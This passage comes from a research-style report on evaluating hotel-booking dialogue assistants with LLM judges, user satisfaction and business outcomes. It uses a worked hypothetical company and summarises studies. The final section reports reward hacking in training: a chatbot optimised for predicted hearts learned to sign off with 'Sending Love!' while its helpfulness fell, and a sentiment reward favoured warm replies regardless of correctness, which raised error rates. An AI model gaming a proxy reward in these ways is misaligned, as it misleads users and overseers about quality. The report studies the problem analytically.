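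Samanta, Shohan and colleagues report a broader preference in *Style over Substance*. Their judges, which included GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Flash, preferred text that sounds like an AI assistant to natural dialogue, and agreed with people barely more than chance would predict (a kappa of 0.11 to 0.17). The judges were rating social conversations among several people, where sounding like an assistant is a flaw. In a hotel booking, one party is an assistant, so the finding carries over only weakly. It may still matter if A writes tersely, as a busy receptionist might, and B writes like a typical chatbot.

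*Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) summarises Google's guidance, which includes a partial remedy. Polished writing can raise a judge's scores on unrelated criteria, which Google calls a halo effect, so the guidance suggests a separate judge for each criterion. The travel company could ask one judge which assistant was clearer, another which was warmer and another which made more unsupported claims. The company could then see whether B wins only on warmth, which it couldn't learn from a single win rate.

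### Self-preference

LLM judges may also favour text that they or a related model wrote. This bias can't explain the preference in the study by Shoaeinaeini and colleagues, because both dialogues in each pair came from the same model. It could matter for the travel company if A and B run on different models and the judge belongs to the same family as one of them.

Researchers disagree about how strongly judges favor their own answers. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, point out that a judge's own bad answers tend to come from questions it finds hard, where its verdict may be little better than a guess. They therefore replaced the judge's bad answer with an equally bad one from another model and measured how likely the judge was to choose it. They counted a judge as favoring itself only to the extent that it was more likely to choose its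 own bad answer than the replacement. On average, the judge's uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that earlier methods had measured. For Llama 3.1 8B on one set of general questions, measured self-preference fell from 39.1% to 6.8%. It fell less for Gemma 2 9B, from 43.5% to 22.9%, so some bias remained. Many of the judges in these tests were small, older models.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) used a different baseline, comparing how a judge ranks its own medical answer with how outside judges rank the same answer. Every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than the outsiders did, and it favoured answers from its own model family by about the same amount. Removing the scoring criteria left the effect in place for seven of the eight judges. Telling the judges which model had written each answer reduced the effect by only about 8%, so hiding the names is not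 much of a safeguard. However, this method can't fully separate favouritism from consistent opinion, because a model that treats mentioning side effects as part of a good medical answer will both write such answers and rank them highly.

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that judges favoured their own answers even when scoring against explicit criteria, and did so more when they recognised the text as their own. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases* found no overall self-preference in GPT-OSS-120b, which both wrote and judged news summaries. The company can avoid this possible bias by choosing a judge from a different model family from both assistants.

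### The question, the instructions and the stated reasons

A small change in the question can alter a judge's answers. Rabbani, Bozdag and Hakkani-Tur (2026), in *From Fact to Judgment*, asked models whether a statement was correct, then placed the same statement in a short dialogue and asked whether the speaker was correct. Performance changed by 9.24% on average. GPT-4o-mini became too agreeable, and Llama-8B-Instruct became too critical. The questions were factual, and the rewording didn't change the right answers.

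A question about which hotel dialogue is better has no such fixed answer, so the wording could matter more. The company could ask the judge two questions about the same pairs: "Which assistant would the customer find more satisfying?" and "Which assistant met the request with less effort for the customer?" If B wins on satisfaction and A on effort, the judge hasn't necessarily made a mistake, because the questions concern different qualities. The company has to decide which quality it cares about.

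Removing something from what the judge reads is more dependable than telling the judge to ignore it. Lukassen and colleagues told every judge to disregard length, but padding still changed the verdicts. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) measured how well a judge's scores on the stated criteria explained its overall verdict, and found that judges depart from those criteria. In the personality study, the instruction to ignore task success may therefore have only partly worked. The company can check its own judge by running the same pairs with and without such an instruction. If the verdicts hardly change, either the judge was already ignoring success or it isn't following the instruction, and the pairs in which only one assistant succeeded can help the company tell which.

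Asking the judge to explain its choice doesn't reliably reveal what influenced it. In *The Silent Judge*, Mari Oriyad, Rohban and Soleymani added irrelevant cues to prompts for judging long answers and creative writing. The cues influenced the verdicts, but the judges' explanations didn't mention them. Similarly, a judge comparing hotel dialogues may have responded to B's warmth even if its explanation is "B was clearer".

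### When people like the same manner

Preferring one manner to another is not an error in itself. People have such preferences too, and a company that serves them should care.

In *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production*, Zhao and Hawkins (2025) had people and LLMs write feedback on performances such as a piano recital. They then showed 156 other people one response of each kind and asked which was better for the situation. The evaluators preferred the LLM's feedback in 66% of trials, ranging from about 58% when the writer had no stated goal to 72% when the goal was to be informative. Both people and models used polite phrasing, so the study didn't compare polite with blunt wording, and evaluators may have preferred the LLM feedback partly because it was clearer. The models also hedged more than people did, even when giving good news. Still, the result shows that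 the way an LLM handles a delicate message can appeal to people as well as to LLM judges.

Judges may also be better at assessing tone than facts. In *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026), GPT-4o and three trained annotators rated conversations about emotionally and ethically sensitive subjects. Agreement was strongest for empathy (rank correlation 0.72) and respectful tone. This may not hold for task dialogues, because someone booking a room gives a reader far fewer emotional cues than a person in distress.

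*Adding Chit-Chat to Enhance Task-Oriented Dialogues* (2020) gave early evidence that people can prefer one task-oriented system over another when their task performance is similar. It added friendly remarks to about 23,800 dialogues, and human evaluators preferred the dialogues with chit-chat. Systems trained on these dialogues performed the tasks about as well as systems trained on the originals, but people rated the chit-chat systems higher.

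According to *Enhancing Task-Oriented Dialogues with Chitchat* (2023), the chit-chat went before or after the original response, which stayed unchanged if no suitable remark was available. This makes it fairly clear that the preference came from the added remarks and not from a better answer to the request. Two later datasets are less controlled because their annotators also rephrased some task responses to fit the new material.

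None of this shows that hotel customers in 2026 want more chat. The appeal of a friendly remark from a machine may have worn off since 2020, and someone who reads one dialogue for a study may enjoy small talk that a frequent traveller finds tiresome. But the company can't dismiss B's 57% as bias just because it comes from B's manner. It has to measure how much each feature affects the judge's preference and compare that with its effect on people's preferences.

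### A rewriting test

The most direct way to find out what moves the judge is to change one feature of a dialogue, keep everything else, and see what happens to the win rate. For the hotel assistants, the company could proceed as follows:

1. Draw 100 of the 237 pairs in which both assistants succeeded. Dialogues with errors can stay in, because every version of a dialogue will contain the same errors.
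2. Have a language model rewrite A's messages in B's warmer tone. It should keep the length, add no facts, questions or promises, and leave the customer's messages and the tool calls alone.
3. Have the model rewrite the warm version back into A's plain tone. This restored version is the baseline.
4. Make two longer versions, one from the restored text and one from the warm text, by repeating information already in the dialogue until each is as long as B's.
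5. Check all the versions, as described below.
6. Have the judge compare each version with B's original dialogue in both orders, counting ties and split verdicts as half a win for each side.

Step 3 removes a common source of error. A model that rewrites a dialogue to make it warmer will also tidy the grammar, break up long sentences and make other changes nobody requested. If the company compared the warm version with A's original, it would measure the effect of those changes along with the effect of warmth. Comparing two rewritten versions cancels out most of these side effects, because both have been through the rewriting model. *RATE* (2024) introduced the double rewrite for this reason, and Bharadwaj and colleagues used it in their flattery test.

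The checks in step 5 matter because rewriting models don't always follow instructions. A program should compare every name, price, date and reference number with the original, and count the words. When *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases* asked four models for summaries of a set length, between 7% and 60% of first drafts were within 10% of that length, depending on the model. The researchers had to send drafts back with the exact word count until they met the length requirement.

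People should read a sample for claims that the program can't detect. "This hotel is perfect for a weekend away" is warm, but it also makes a claim about the hotel that the database may not support. If such sentences get through, the test will mix warmth with made-up claims, as the adapting assistants in the personality study may have done.

The readers should also confirm that the tone changed. An LLM can help if the company first compares its labels with human ones. In *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026), an LLM matched the researchers' label for 91% of the 43 politeness rewrites on which both researchers agreed. On the feedback that Zhao and Hawkins collected, it matched only 70% of the labels and recognised one of 14 indirect criticisms. The people who assigned those labels knew what the speaker really thought, but the LLM did not. An LLM should recognise obvious warmth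 more easily than veiled criticism.

Suppose the company gets these results:

| Version of A's dialogue | B wins | A wins | Tie or split | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain (restored) | 56 | 20 | 24 | 68% |
| Plain, as long as B's | 54 | 24 | 22 | 65% |
| Warm, same length as A's | 40 | 34 | 26 | 53% |
| Warm, as long as B's | 38 | 38 | 24 | 50% |

Making A warmer lowers B's score by 15 points, and making it longer lowers the score by 3. The margin of error for each effect depends on how much the change in score varies from pair to pair. If the standard deviation is 0.4, the 95% margin for 100 pairs is 1.96 × 0.4 / √100, or about ±8 points. The effect of warmth is then clearly real and explains most of this judge's preference for B, while the effect of length could be zero or as much as 11 points in A's favour.

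The company should also run the test in reverse by making B's dialogues plainer, because a judge might reward warmth in one assistant more than it penalises plainness in the other. These rewrites will probably need more correction. In *RewardExplainer* (2026), GPT-5-mini graded direct rewrites from 1 to 10, and the average was 9.38 for adding an attribute but 7.97 for removing one. If some of B's warmth remains after the rewrite, the test will understate the effect of warmth.

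To find out whether people share the judge's preference, the company can show them the plain and warm versions of the same A dialogues. Bharadwaj and colleagues collected three human judgments for each of 100 pairs per feature and calculated two figures. The skew is how often the judge picks the version with more of the feature, and they compared it with how often people did. The miscalibration rate is how often the judge's choice differs from the majority choice of the people who saw that pair.

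The company needs both figures because the judge and the people can choose the warm version equally often and still disagree on many pairs. If each chooses it in 70% of pairs, but their choices are unrelated, they will disagree on 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of pairs. Both would favor warmth overall without agreeing on when it suits the conversation. If people split evenly between the two versions while the judge picks the warm one 80% of the time, the judge overrates warmth, and the 53% from the warm version of A is a fairer estimate of B's lead than the original 68%.

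Those last three points above an even split are within the margin of error. If a larger test confirmed them, they could come from B's closing question or from the confirmations that A sometimes skips. The rewrites couldn't copy the question into A's dialogues, because the customer would have had to answer it, and changing A's tone wouldn't add the missing confirmations.

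## Comparing both scores with real users and outcomes

The rewriting test can show how much warmth affects the judge, and a panel of readers can show whether it affects people too. But the readers aren't booking hotel rooms themselves, and neither were the annotators who checked 175 pairs in the personality study. To learn which score to trust more, the travel company has to compare both with what customers report and what happens to their bookings.

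### Weighing success against effort

The oldest method for this in dialogue research estimates how much task success and effort contribute to user satisfaction. *PARADISE* (Walker, Litman and colleagues, 1997) revisited an earlier comparison of two spoken train-timetable systems. One asked callers to confirm each detail ("Do you want to go from Trento to Milano?"), while the other included its guess in its next question. The confirming system completed more requests, but its dialogues were about twice as long, and the original researchers couldn't tell which difference mattered more.

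Walker and colleagues proposed this formula:

Performance = α·N(κ) − Σ wᵢ·N(cᵢ)

Here κ is task success, measured as the share of details (cities, times) that the dialogue got right, corrected for chance. If 79.5% are right and chance would give 7.9%, κ is (0.795 − 0.079) / (1 − 0.079), or about 0.78. Each cᵢ is a cost, such as the number of utterances or the number of repairs (utterances that correct a misunderstanding). N subtracts a measure's mean and divides by its standard deviation to make measures in different units comparable. The weights α and wᵢ come from a linear regression that predicts users' satisfaction ratings from task success and the costs.

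The paper illustrates the method with 16 invented users, eight for each system. Only success and repairs predicted satisfaction significantly, with weights of 0.40 and 0.78:

| | Confirming system | Guessing system |
|---|---|---|
| Mean satisfaction (1 to 6) | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| Mean κ | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| N(κ) | +0.24 | −0.24 |
| Mean repair utterances | 27 | 10.1 |
| N(repairs) | +0.69 | −0.69 |
| Performance | 0.40 × 0.24 − 0.78 × 0.69 = −0.44 | +0.44 |

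In these data, repairs lowered satisfaction more than extra success raised it, so the system that succeeded less often scored higher overall, though the difference was not statistically significant. The equation explained 92% of the variance in satisfaction, but the ratings were made up, so this figure is not evidence about real users. The number of utterances dropped out of the equation because it correlated with repairs at 0.91, so such an equation can omit a factor that users dislike.

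The hotel assistants have the same success rate, so their scores differ only through the other terms. Suppose the weights estimated from a customer survey are −0.30 for number of turns and +0.20 for warmth. B is 0.5 standard deviations above average in turns and 0.6 above in warmth, and A is equally far below average on both. B then scores 0.20 × 0.6 − 0.30 × 0.5 = −0.03 and A scores +0.03, so B's warmth doesn't quite make up for its longer dialogues. If the weight for warmth were 0.30, the order would reverse. The company can estimate these weights only if warmth and length vary among each assistant's own dialogues. Otherwise the regression can't separate their effects from those of other differences between A and B.

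Walker and colleagues warned against applying weights from one system or task to another. In *The PARADISE Evaluation Framework* (2006), Hajdinjak and Mihelič added that researchers had paid too little attention to their choice of regression parameters and to the effects of normalisation.

A study presented at the SIGDIAL dialogue conference in August 2026 shows why such warnings matter. Pourghasemi Fatideh, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy and Satisfaction in Multi-Turn LLM Dialogues for NFR Assessment*, had programmers ask GitHub Copilot, an LLM coding assistant, whether a medical records program met requirements drawn from US health privacy law. They started with 21 possible predictors of satisfaction and removed the least significant one at a time until three remained:

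Satisfaction = −0.583·N(words per reply) − 0.485·N(turns that give data) + 0.422·N(turns that take the initiative)

With task success as a fourth predictor, the model explained 42% of the variance in satisfaction. Task success dropped out at p = 0.134, which implies that the remaining three predictors explain about 37%. That figure is probably still too high, because the researchers used the same 32 dialogues to choose the predictors and fit the model. All 21 predictors together explained 73%, but 21 columns of random numbers would explain about 68% (21/31) on average.

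The individual weights are also uncertain. The researchers interpret the second as a dislike of information dumping, but the number of turns that give data correlated with the total number of turns at 0.98, so users may instead have disliked long conversations. In one dialogue the assistant took the initiative 12 times, against an average of about one, and that dialogue may account for much of the third weight. The lack of a success term doesn't show that users didn't care about success, because a sample of 32 can easily miss a moderate effect, and task completion averaged 0.90 out of 1, which left little variation. The study does give the travel company a reason to test whether B's longer replies annoy customers.

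### What people value besides completion

Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2022), in *Understanding User Satisfaction with Task-oriented Dialogue Systems*, compared measures of usefulness with measures of experience. Five crowd workers rated each of 40 film-recommendation dialogues on six aspects and gave an overall impression. The researchers then calculated how much of the variation in overall impression each group of aspects explained:

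| Aspects | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Task completion alone | 69% |
| Interest arousal alone (making the user curious about an unfamiliar film) | 70% |
| Task completion and relevance | 76% |
| Interest arousal, understanding, interestingness and efficiency | 80% |
| All six | 84% |

Experience therefore added about eight points to what usefulness explained. Efficiency, defined as a suitable suggestion within the first three exchanges, had the weakest link to satisfaction of the four aspects rated for whole dialogues. The workers rated 64% of the inefficient dialogues satisfactory, and their comments suggest that a good film at the end made up for the extra turns. Some workers objected when the recommender gave its own opinion of a film, so customers might also object when an assistant tells them their hotel suits a weekend away.

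These percentages are much higher than a survey of hotel customers would produce. One worker gave all the ratings for each dialogue, and a worker who liked a dialogue overall would tend to rate everything about it higher. The workers were also observers, and both speakers in the dialogues were people. Choosing a film is more open-ended than booking a room for fixed dates, so making the user curious probably matters less to the travel company.

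### How weakly performance and preference correlate

Usability researchers had the same problem long before LLM judges. *Meta-Analysis of Correlations Among Usability Measures* (Hornbæk and Law, 2007) cites a review by Nielsen and Levy, which found that users preferred the interface they performed best with in about 75% of 57 studies. Hornbæk and Law calculated correlations from the raw data of 73 later studies. Effectiveness (such as few errors) correlated with satisfaction at only 0.164, and efficiency (such as speed) at 0.196. A correlation of 0.164 means that effectiveness accounts for less than 3% of the variation in satisfaction.

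The two reviews conflict less than they seem to, because Nielsen and Levy counted how often performance and preference agreed, while Hornbæk and Law measured how strongly they were correlated. The correlation between effectiveness and satisfaction is weak, but its direction is fairly dependable, since it was positive in 86% of the studies that measured both. In the studies that recorded both errors and preference, the error rate was about 13% with the preferred interface and 18% with the other.

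The timing of the question also changes the result. *Correlations Among Prototypical Usability Metrics* (2009) analysed 90 usability tests and found correlations of 0.44 to 0.60 when users rated each task, but only 0.16 to 0.24 when they gave a single satisfaction rating for the whole test. The travel company should therefore ask about a booking straight after the conversation rather than in a general survey. It should also use an established questionnaire, since Hornbæk and Law found that questionnaires written for a single study were less reliable on average, and some were very poor.

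Most of this research concerns screens, menus and pointing devices, so the exact correlations don't carry over to conversation. It does show that it is normal for systems to tie on task success but differ in preference, so this result alone is no reason to think either measure is faulty.

### Judges compared with users' own reports

A judge asked about satisfaction is predicting something users can report directly, so researchers can check its answers. Türkmen and Keleş (2026), in *Whom to Trust?*, did this at Trendyol, Türkiye's largest online shop, with about 150,000 real interactions. Trendyol's assistant answers questions about products by drawing on earlier answers to similar questions. Shoppers could give each answer a thumbs up or down, and those who were dissatisfied could choose a reason. Four judges predicted both:

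| | Satisfied | Agreement with shoppers | κ | Of the dissatisfied: answer incomplete | Of the dissatisfied: answer misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shoppers | 77.2% | – | – | 62.3% | 14.2% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 64.5% | 0.15 | 37.4% | 62.0% |
| o4-mini | 76.3% | 72.5% | 0.23 | 45.1% | 52.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.6% | 73.5% | 0.20 | 45.7% | 52.8% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 78.7% | 75.0% | 0.27 | 59.1% | 39.2% |

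Three of the four judges came within four points of the true satisfaction rate, but they often disagreed with shoppers about which answers were satisfactory. An evaluator that marked every shopper as satisfied would have agreed with shoppers 77.2% of the time, more often than any of the four judges did. The judges also differed from shoppers on why answers were unsatisfactory. Shoppers called 15.7% of the unsatisfactory answers unclear, while every judge did so for less than 1%.

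Part of this gap comes from the judges' prompt. The judges saw the earlier answers that the assistant had drawn on, which shoppers could not see, and had to penalise anything those answers didn't support. They also had to reward the assistant for replying "I don't know" when a shopper demanded something, such as being sent the red version. Gemini and Claude marked the replies to about 88% of such demands as satisfactory, while 74% of the shoppers who made them did the same. The judges were scoring a mixture of satisfaction and correct procedure, and a better prompt might have brought their scores closer to the shoppers'.

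The Trendyol users were real customers with real questions, which is rare in this research. However, the assistant only answered questions and did not change a database, the ratings came only from shoppers who chose to give them, and all four judges are now old.

The September 2026 study by Züfle and colleagues also compared judges with participants' own reports, using 1,636 video calls between strangers who had agreed to talk for at least 25 minutes. Surveys after each call scored how successful the participants thought it was. The best judge's ratings, from Phi-4-Multimodal, correlated with this score at 0.32. Comparing two calls directly had no clear advantage over rating them separately, and it failed badly for judges with a strong position bias. Phi-4-Multimodal identified the better call in 93.6% of the easy pairs (the most successful calls against the least successful) when it rated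 each call separately, but in 50.0%, the same as guessing, when it compared them directly. Qwen3.5-27B, the best judge at direct comparison, did about equally well both ways, with 91.0% of the easy pairs from direct comparison and 90.3% from separate ratings. On more typical pairs, it scored 64.8% from direct comparison and 62.8% from separate ratings, while always choosing the longer call would have scored 61.3%.

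These calls are much less like a hotel booking than the Trendyol questions are, because strangers getting acquainted have no task to complete. The longer call was usually better here, but the shorter one was usually better in the same study's flight-booking calls, so a judge that has learned to favor longer conversations would be wrong about many bookings. The judges were also fairly small open-weight models, so stronger ones might do better.

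The closest match to the hotel case is *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which replaced τ-bench's simulated customer with 451 people. They role-played 165 airline and retail tasks with an assistant running on GPT-5.2, with three different people playing each task, and then filled in a survey. GPT-5.1 completed the same survey for the same conversations. On average, it rated the assistant 1.11 points higher than people did on a three-point scale for how human the assistant seemed, and 0.83 points higher on a five-point scale for willingness to use it again. GPT-5.1 was slightly stricter than people about whether the task had succeeded.

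This leniency affects the choice between A and B only if the judge overrates one style more than the other, as the hotel judge may do with warmth. The study used only one assistant, so it can't show whether that happens.

### Users who accept a wrong answer

Users' reports can also be wrong. In the study by Pourghasemi Fatideh and colleagues, one requirement was that the medical program should have procedures for creating passwords. Copilot pointed to the file ResetPasswordAction.java, which resets an existing password rather than creating a new one. The participant, a programmer who could have opened the file, marked "strongly agree".

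That was typical of the study. Participants rated Copilot's verdicts, reasoning and code references between 3.27 and 3.34 out of 4 on average, and agreed with 91% to 94% of them. Compared with answers agreed by two experts, the verdicts scored 0.381 on F1, an accuracy measure from 0 to 1, and the code references scored 0.203. The second figure must contain an error, because it is higher than both the precision (0.151) and the recall (0.142) it combines. But all three are low, so the code references still matched the experts' poorly. Copilot's reasoning scored 0.520 for similarity to the experts' text, which doesn't mean that half of it was wrong.

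The Trendyol shoppers had less chance of noticing errors. When the earlier answers had little to do with the question, 61.1% of shoppers were still satisfied, while the judges put the figure between 35% and 53%. The judges could see that the assistant had little relevant information. In those cases, a judge's low score may better indicate whether the answer was correct, while a thumbs up may better indicate how the shopper felt when reading it.

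On τ-bench, Zhou and colleagues found almost no relation between people's judgments of task success and the benchmark's reward. People judged the task a success in 70.6% of the dialogues that scored 0. Of the dialogues that scored 1, they judged 33% a failure or only a partial success, so they judged at most 67% a full success. Some of the dialogues that scored 1 were correct refusals, which the customer may not have counted as success.

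The paper treats this as a failure of the reward, but many users were probably mistaken too. They saw the assistant's messages and traces of its tool calls, but not the correct final state. When experts in the study by Vaghasiya and colleagues checked runs of a later version of the benchmark, they overturned only about a tenth of the official verdicts. The older version used here has known faults in its tasks and rewards, so some of the users who disagreed with a 0 were surely right, though the results don't show how many.

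Customers who use the hotel assistants are the best judges of whether the conversation was tiresome and whether the hotel suited them. But they can't reliably tell whether the booking has the right dates until they read the confirmation or arrive. A thumbs up straight after the conversation should therefore count as evidence about the experience, and the company has to check the booking separately.

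### Judged quality and completed sales

Outcomes avoid the problem of users who don't know what happened. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce*, tested whether a judge's scores went with sales on a large Chinese matchmaking platform, where parents pay for help in finding partners for their adult children. In the study's second phase, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 60 conversations between parents and human consultants on seven dimensions. Payment records showed that 25 of them had led to a purchase. The intervals in the last column are approximate and follow from the sample size:

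| Dimension | Correlation with purchase (ρ) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Need elicitation (finding out what the parent wants) | 0.368 | 0.13 to 0.57 |
| Pacing (judging when to press on and when to wait) | 0.354 | 0.11 to 0.56 |
| Empathy | 0.178 | −0.08 to 0.41 |
| Product accuracy | 0.156 | −0.10 to 0.39 |
| Handling objections | 0.143 | −0.12 to 0.39 |
| Consistency with the brand | 0.138 | −0.12 to 0.38 |
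| Memory of the conversation | 0.018 | −0.24 to 0.28 |

Only need elicitation and pacing remained significant after a correction for testing seven dimensions. The other five showed no clear association, but the sample is too small to rule one out. The interval for empathy, the dimension closest to B's warmth, ranges from a slightly negative association to a positive one stronger than the estimate for pacing. The study therefore doesn't show that empathy matters less than pacing, and it would be too soon for a company to drop empathy from its scoring on this evidence.

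An overall score with the platform's original weights had a correlation of 0.272 with purchase, lower than either of the two best dimensions alone. After a pilot with 14 conversations, the researchers had devised different weights, giving pacing 40% and memory 0%. On the 60 new conversations, those weights raised the correlation to 0.351. The researchers haven't tested whether chance could explain the improvement, but the idea is sound, because averaging in scores that have no bearing on the outcome obscures the ones that do.

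The correlations also can't show that better pacing causes sales. A parent who already wants to buy is easier to talk to, which may make the consultant's pacing look better. Anyone repeating the study should end each transcript before the sale, since a judge that can see the payment may rate the earlier conversation higher.

This setting is very different from hotel booking. All 60 conversations were with human consultants, and some of the parents were less interested in a sale than the platform was. A purchase is also not always a lasting success. Half of the platform's successful conversations showed signs of lost trust after payment, and 43% mentioned a refund. Similarly, the travel company's database would count a booking as a success on the day of the conversation, even if the customer cancelled it the next morning.

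Pooling conversations from different systems can make higher quality appear to hurt sales, as happened in the pilot. It mixed human consultants with an AI one, and the conversations that led to a sale scored lower on average (2.48 out of 5) than those that didn't (2.70). This gap was mostly a difference between the human and AI groups, because the researchers had drawn the human conversations from completed sales, while the ten AI conversations had produced no sales and scored slightly higher. The gap disappeared when the second phase used only human consultants.

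### Simulated customers and real ones

Both of the travel company's scores come from dialogues with a simulated customer, so both depend on how closely it resembles a real one. Zhou and colleagues tested 31 models as the customer on the same 165 tasks, with the same assistant. These are the results for GPT-4o:

| Share of the customer's turns that | GPT-4o | People |
|---|---|---|
| contain three words or fewer | 1.0% | 29.0% |
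| contain a polite expression | 49.0% | 15.3% |
| express uncertainty | 14.6% | 7.3% |
| change course or suggest an alternative | 19.1% | 8.4% |

In one task, a person and GPT-4o each played a customer returning an air purifier. When the assistant asked for a name and postcode, the person typed "Daiki Johnson 80273", and the return took eight turns. GPT-4o gave the same details in full sentences, explained that it didn't remember the order number, and finished in three turns. In another task, when the assistant looked up the wrong flight reservation, the person repeated "Wrong reservation", while GPT-4o apologised and offered the assistant something else to do.

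Simulated customers can make the assistant's job easier. It completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers, and its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose models than with people. Its success rate was lower with four models trained specifically to imitate users, but Zhou and colleagues attribute this to those models' difficulty in following the task instructions. They also prompted GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and show frustration. This made it less polite, as people are, but it expressed more uncertainty than people do, and its overall resemblance to them fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

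The inflation may differ between A and B. When a simulated customer gives the dates, budget and number of guests in the first message, the assistant doesn't have to ask for them, as it would with a real customer who types "hotel friday". Although A and B tie at 85%, B could do better than A with real customers if its habit of asking questions helps in such cases, or worse if they abandon the conversation during its pleasantries.

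Simulated customers can distort the judged preference too, because the judge reads the customer's replies as well as the assistant's. A polite simulated customer will thank B for its kind remarks and answer its closing question. A real customer might write "just book it", which a competent judge would take as a sign that B's manner was unwelcome. Nobody has measured how much this changes a win rate, but the company can easily find out by having the judge compare dialogues with real customers.

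The people in this study were mostly English-speaking Americans pretending to want a refund, and an LLM had screened out conversations in which they strayed too far from their instructions. Real customers probably differ from the simulated ones even more than these participants did. The counts are also rough, because the software searched for words and phrases and couldn't detect whether a change of course followed a mistake by the assistant.

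Zhou and colleagues suggest still using simulation for broad comparisons, then having people complete a smaller set of tasks that covers each domain and includes both easy and hard ones, and reporting whether the ranking stays the same. The travel company could use 60 of its 300 tasks, with hard ones well represented. With 60 tasks, it would detect a large reversal but not a difference of a few points.

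### A trial with the company's own customers

The most direct evidence would come from sending real customers to A or B at random. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of three percentage points around a success rate of 85%, the company needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.85 × 0.15 / 0.03² ≈ 2,200

customers for each assistant. With 10,000 booking requests a month, that takes about two weeks.

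Without a stored correct result, the company has to define success by what happens after the conversation. It could count a booking as successful if it still stands a week later and the customer has neither corrected it nor called the service desk about it. The measure should include customers who gave up without booking, or an assistant that drives people away would look better than it is. Staff can check a sample of bookings against the transcripts to find errors that customers haven't noticed yet.

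To measure satisfaction, the company should ask customers one short question right after the conversation, and ask those who travelled another after their stay. It should also compare the share of customers who answer for each assistant. If 25% of B's customers reply but only 15% of A's do, a difference in the assistants' ratings may reflect who replied.

The judge should then score the same conversations. The tempting check is whether customers were happier with the dialogues the judge liked, but that can mislead in the same way as the matchmaking pilot. Suppose 500 customers of each assistant answer the question:

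| | A: customers | A: satisfied | B: customers | B: satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge approves of the dialogue | 200 | 170 (85%) | 400 | 280 (70%) |
| Judge disapproves | 300 | 240 (80%) | 100 | 65 (65%) |
| All | 500 | 410 (82%) | 500 | 345 (69%) |

For each assistant, customers were five points more satisfied with the dialogues the judge approved, so its approval is somewhat informative. But it approved 80% of B's dialogues and only 40% of A's, while customers were 13 points more satisfied with A. A judge can therefore identify an assistant's better conversations and still rank two assistants in the wrong order. The Trendyol study covered a single assistant, so even perfect agreement with shoppers wouldn't have ruled out this error.

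The company therefore has to look at the bottom row, where the trial shows directly which assistant customers prefer. But the trial tests the judge on only one comparison, and a judge that guessed would get it right half the time. If the company records both the judge's verdict and the customers' preference in every later trial, it will gradually learn how often the two agree.

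## What happens when a system is trained on one of the scores

So far the travel company has used its scores to compare two finished assistants. Its developers could also train one of them on a score with reinforcement learning. The assistant writes several replies at the same point in a dialogue, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring replies more likely. Over many repetitions, the assistant shifts towards whatever raises the score, including anything the score rewards by mistake.

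A score has to be more reliable for training a system than for comparing two assistants. Suppose the judge can't tell a real booking from a false announcement of one. If neither assistant makes false announcements, this weakness doesn't affect the comparison. In training, a few false announcements among thousands of sampled replies can be enough to teach the system to make them, because each earns a high score and makes the next one more likely.

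In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used one score at Meta first to predict the results of live tests and then as a training reward. They built a model that predicts whether users of the company's general chatbot will react to a reply with a heart. Across ten versions of the chatbot that Meta had not optimised for hearts, the predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in live tests. The researchers then added predicted hearts to the existing training rewards for helpfulness and safety. At a low weight, hearts from real users rose by 9.7%, and at three times that weight they rose by 28%. Scores for helpfulness and safety fell, and helpfulness fell further at the higher weight. Too much optimisation produced a chatbot that kept signing off with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!", probably because users often send a heart to end a conversation.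 The model had correctly predicted that hearts would rise, but the increase was no longer a sign of better answers.

### Sentiment and success rewards in LUSTER

*All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue* (Feng, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar test on LUSTER, a system that books hotels and trains. LUSTER first learned to imitate about 8,400 MultiWOZ dialogues. At each turn it identifies what the user wants, queries the database, plans a reply and writes it. The full version also labels the user's emotion and picks a manner, such as apologetic or enthusiastic, before it writes.

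LUSTER was then trained with a simulated user under two rewards. The sentiment reward is based on the user's next turn. The system writes six alternative replies, and the simulated user's reaction to each is scored +1 (positive), 0 (neutral) or −1 (negative). Each reply's reward is its score minus the average of the six scores, with the result divided by their standard deviation. If two reactions are positive, three neutral and one negative, the rewards are about +1.2, −0.2 and −1.7. Training therefore makes a plain, correct answer that leaves the user neutral less likely and a warmer one more likely, whether or not the warmer one is correct.

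The success reward covers the whole dialogue. Reaching the goal earns 80 points, failing costs 40, and each turn before the last costs 1. A separate network estimates how much each reply changes the expected total, and the combined reward is

R = 0.1 × (change in expected total) + sentiment reward

Success and failure are 120 points apart, so a reply that raises the chance of success by 10 percentage points gains roughly 0.1 × 0.1 × 120 = 1.2, about as much as a pleased user adds in the example above.

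Feng and colleagues tested each version in 3,000 simulated dialogues and repeated the experiment with a second base model. Sentiment is the average reaction per turn. Concept errors are details that a reply omits or invents, compared with the system's own plan for that reply.

| Training | Llama 3.2 3B: success | Sentiment | Concept errors | Phi-3.5-mini: success | Sentiment | Concept errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
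| Base system | 54.4% | 0.327 | 1.69% | 47.2% | 0.299 | 1.73% |
| Emotion labels, no rewards | 54.7% | 0.342 | 1.50% | 47.5% | 0.310 | 1.38% |
| Labels and sentiment reward | 49.0% | 0.404 | 2.19% | 49.8% | 0.345 | 1.79% |
| Labels and success reward | 56.9% | 0.339 | 1.89% | 50.8% | 0.324 | 1.51% |
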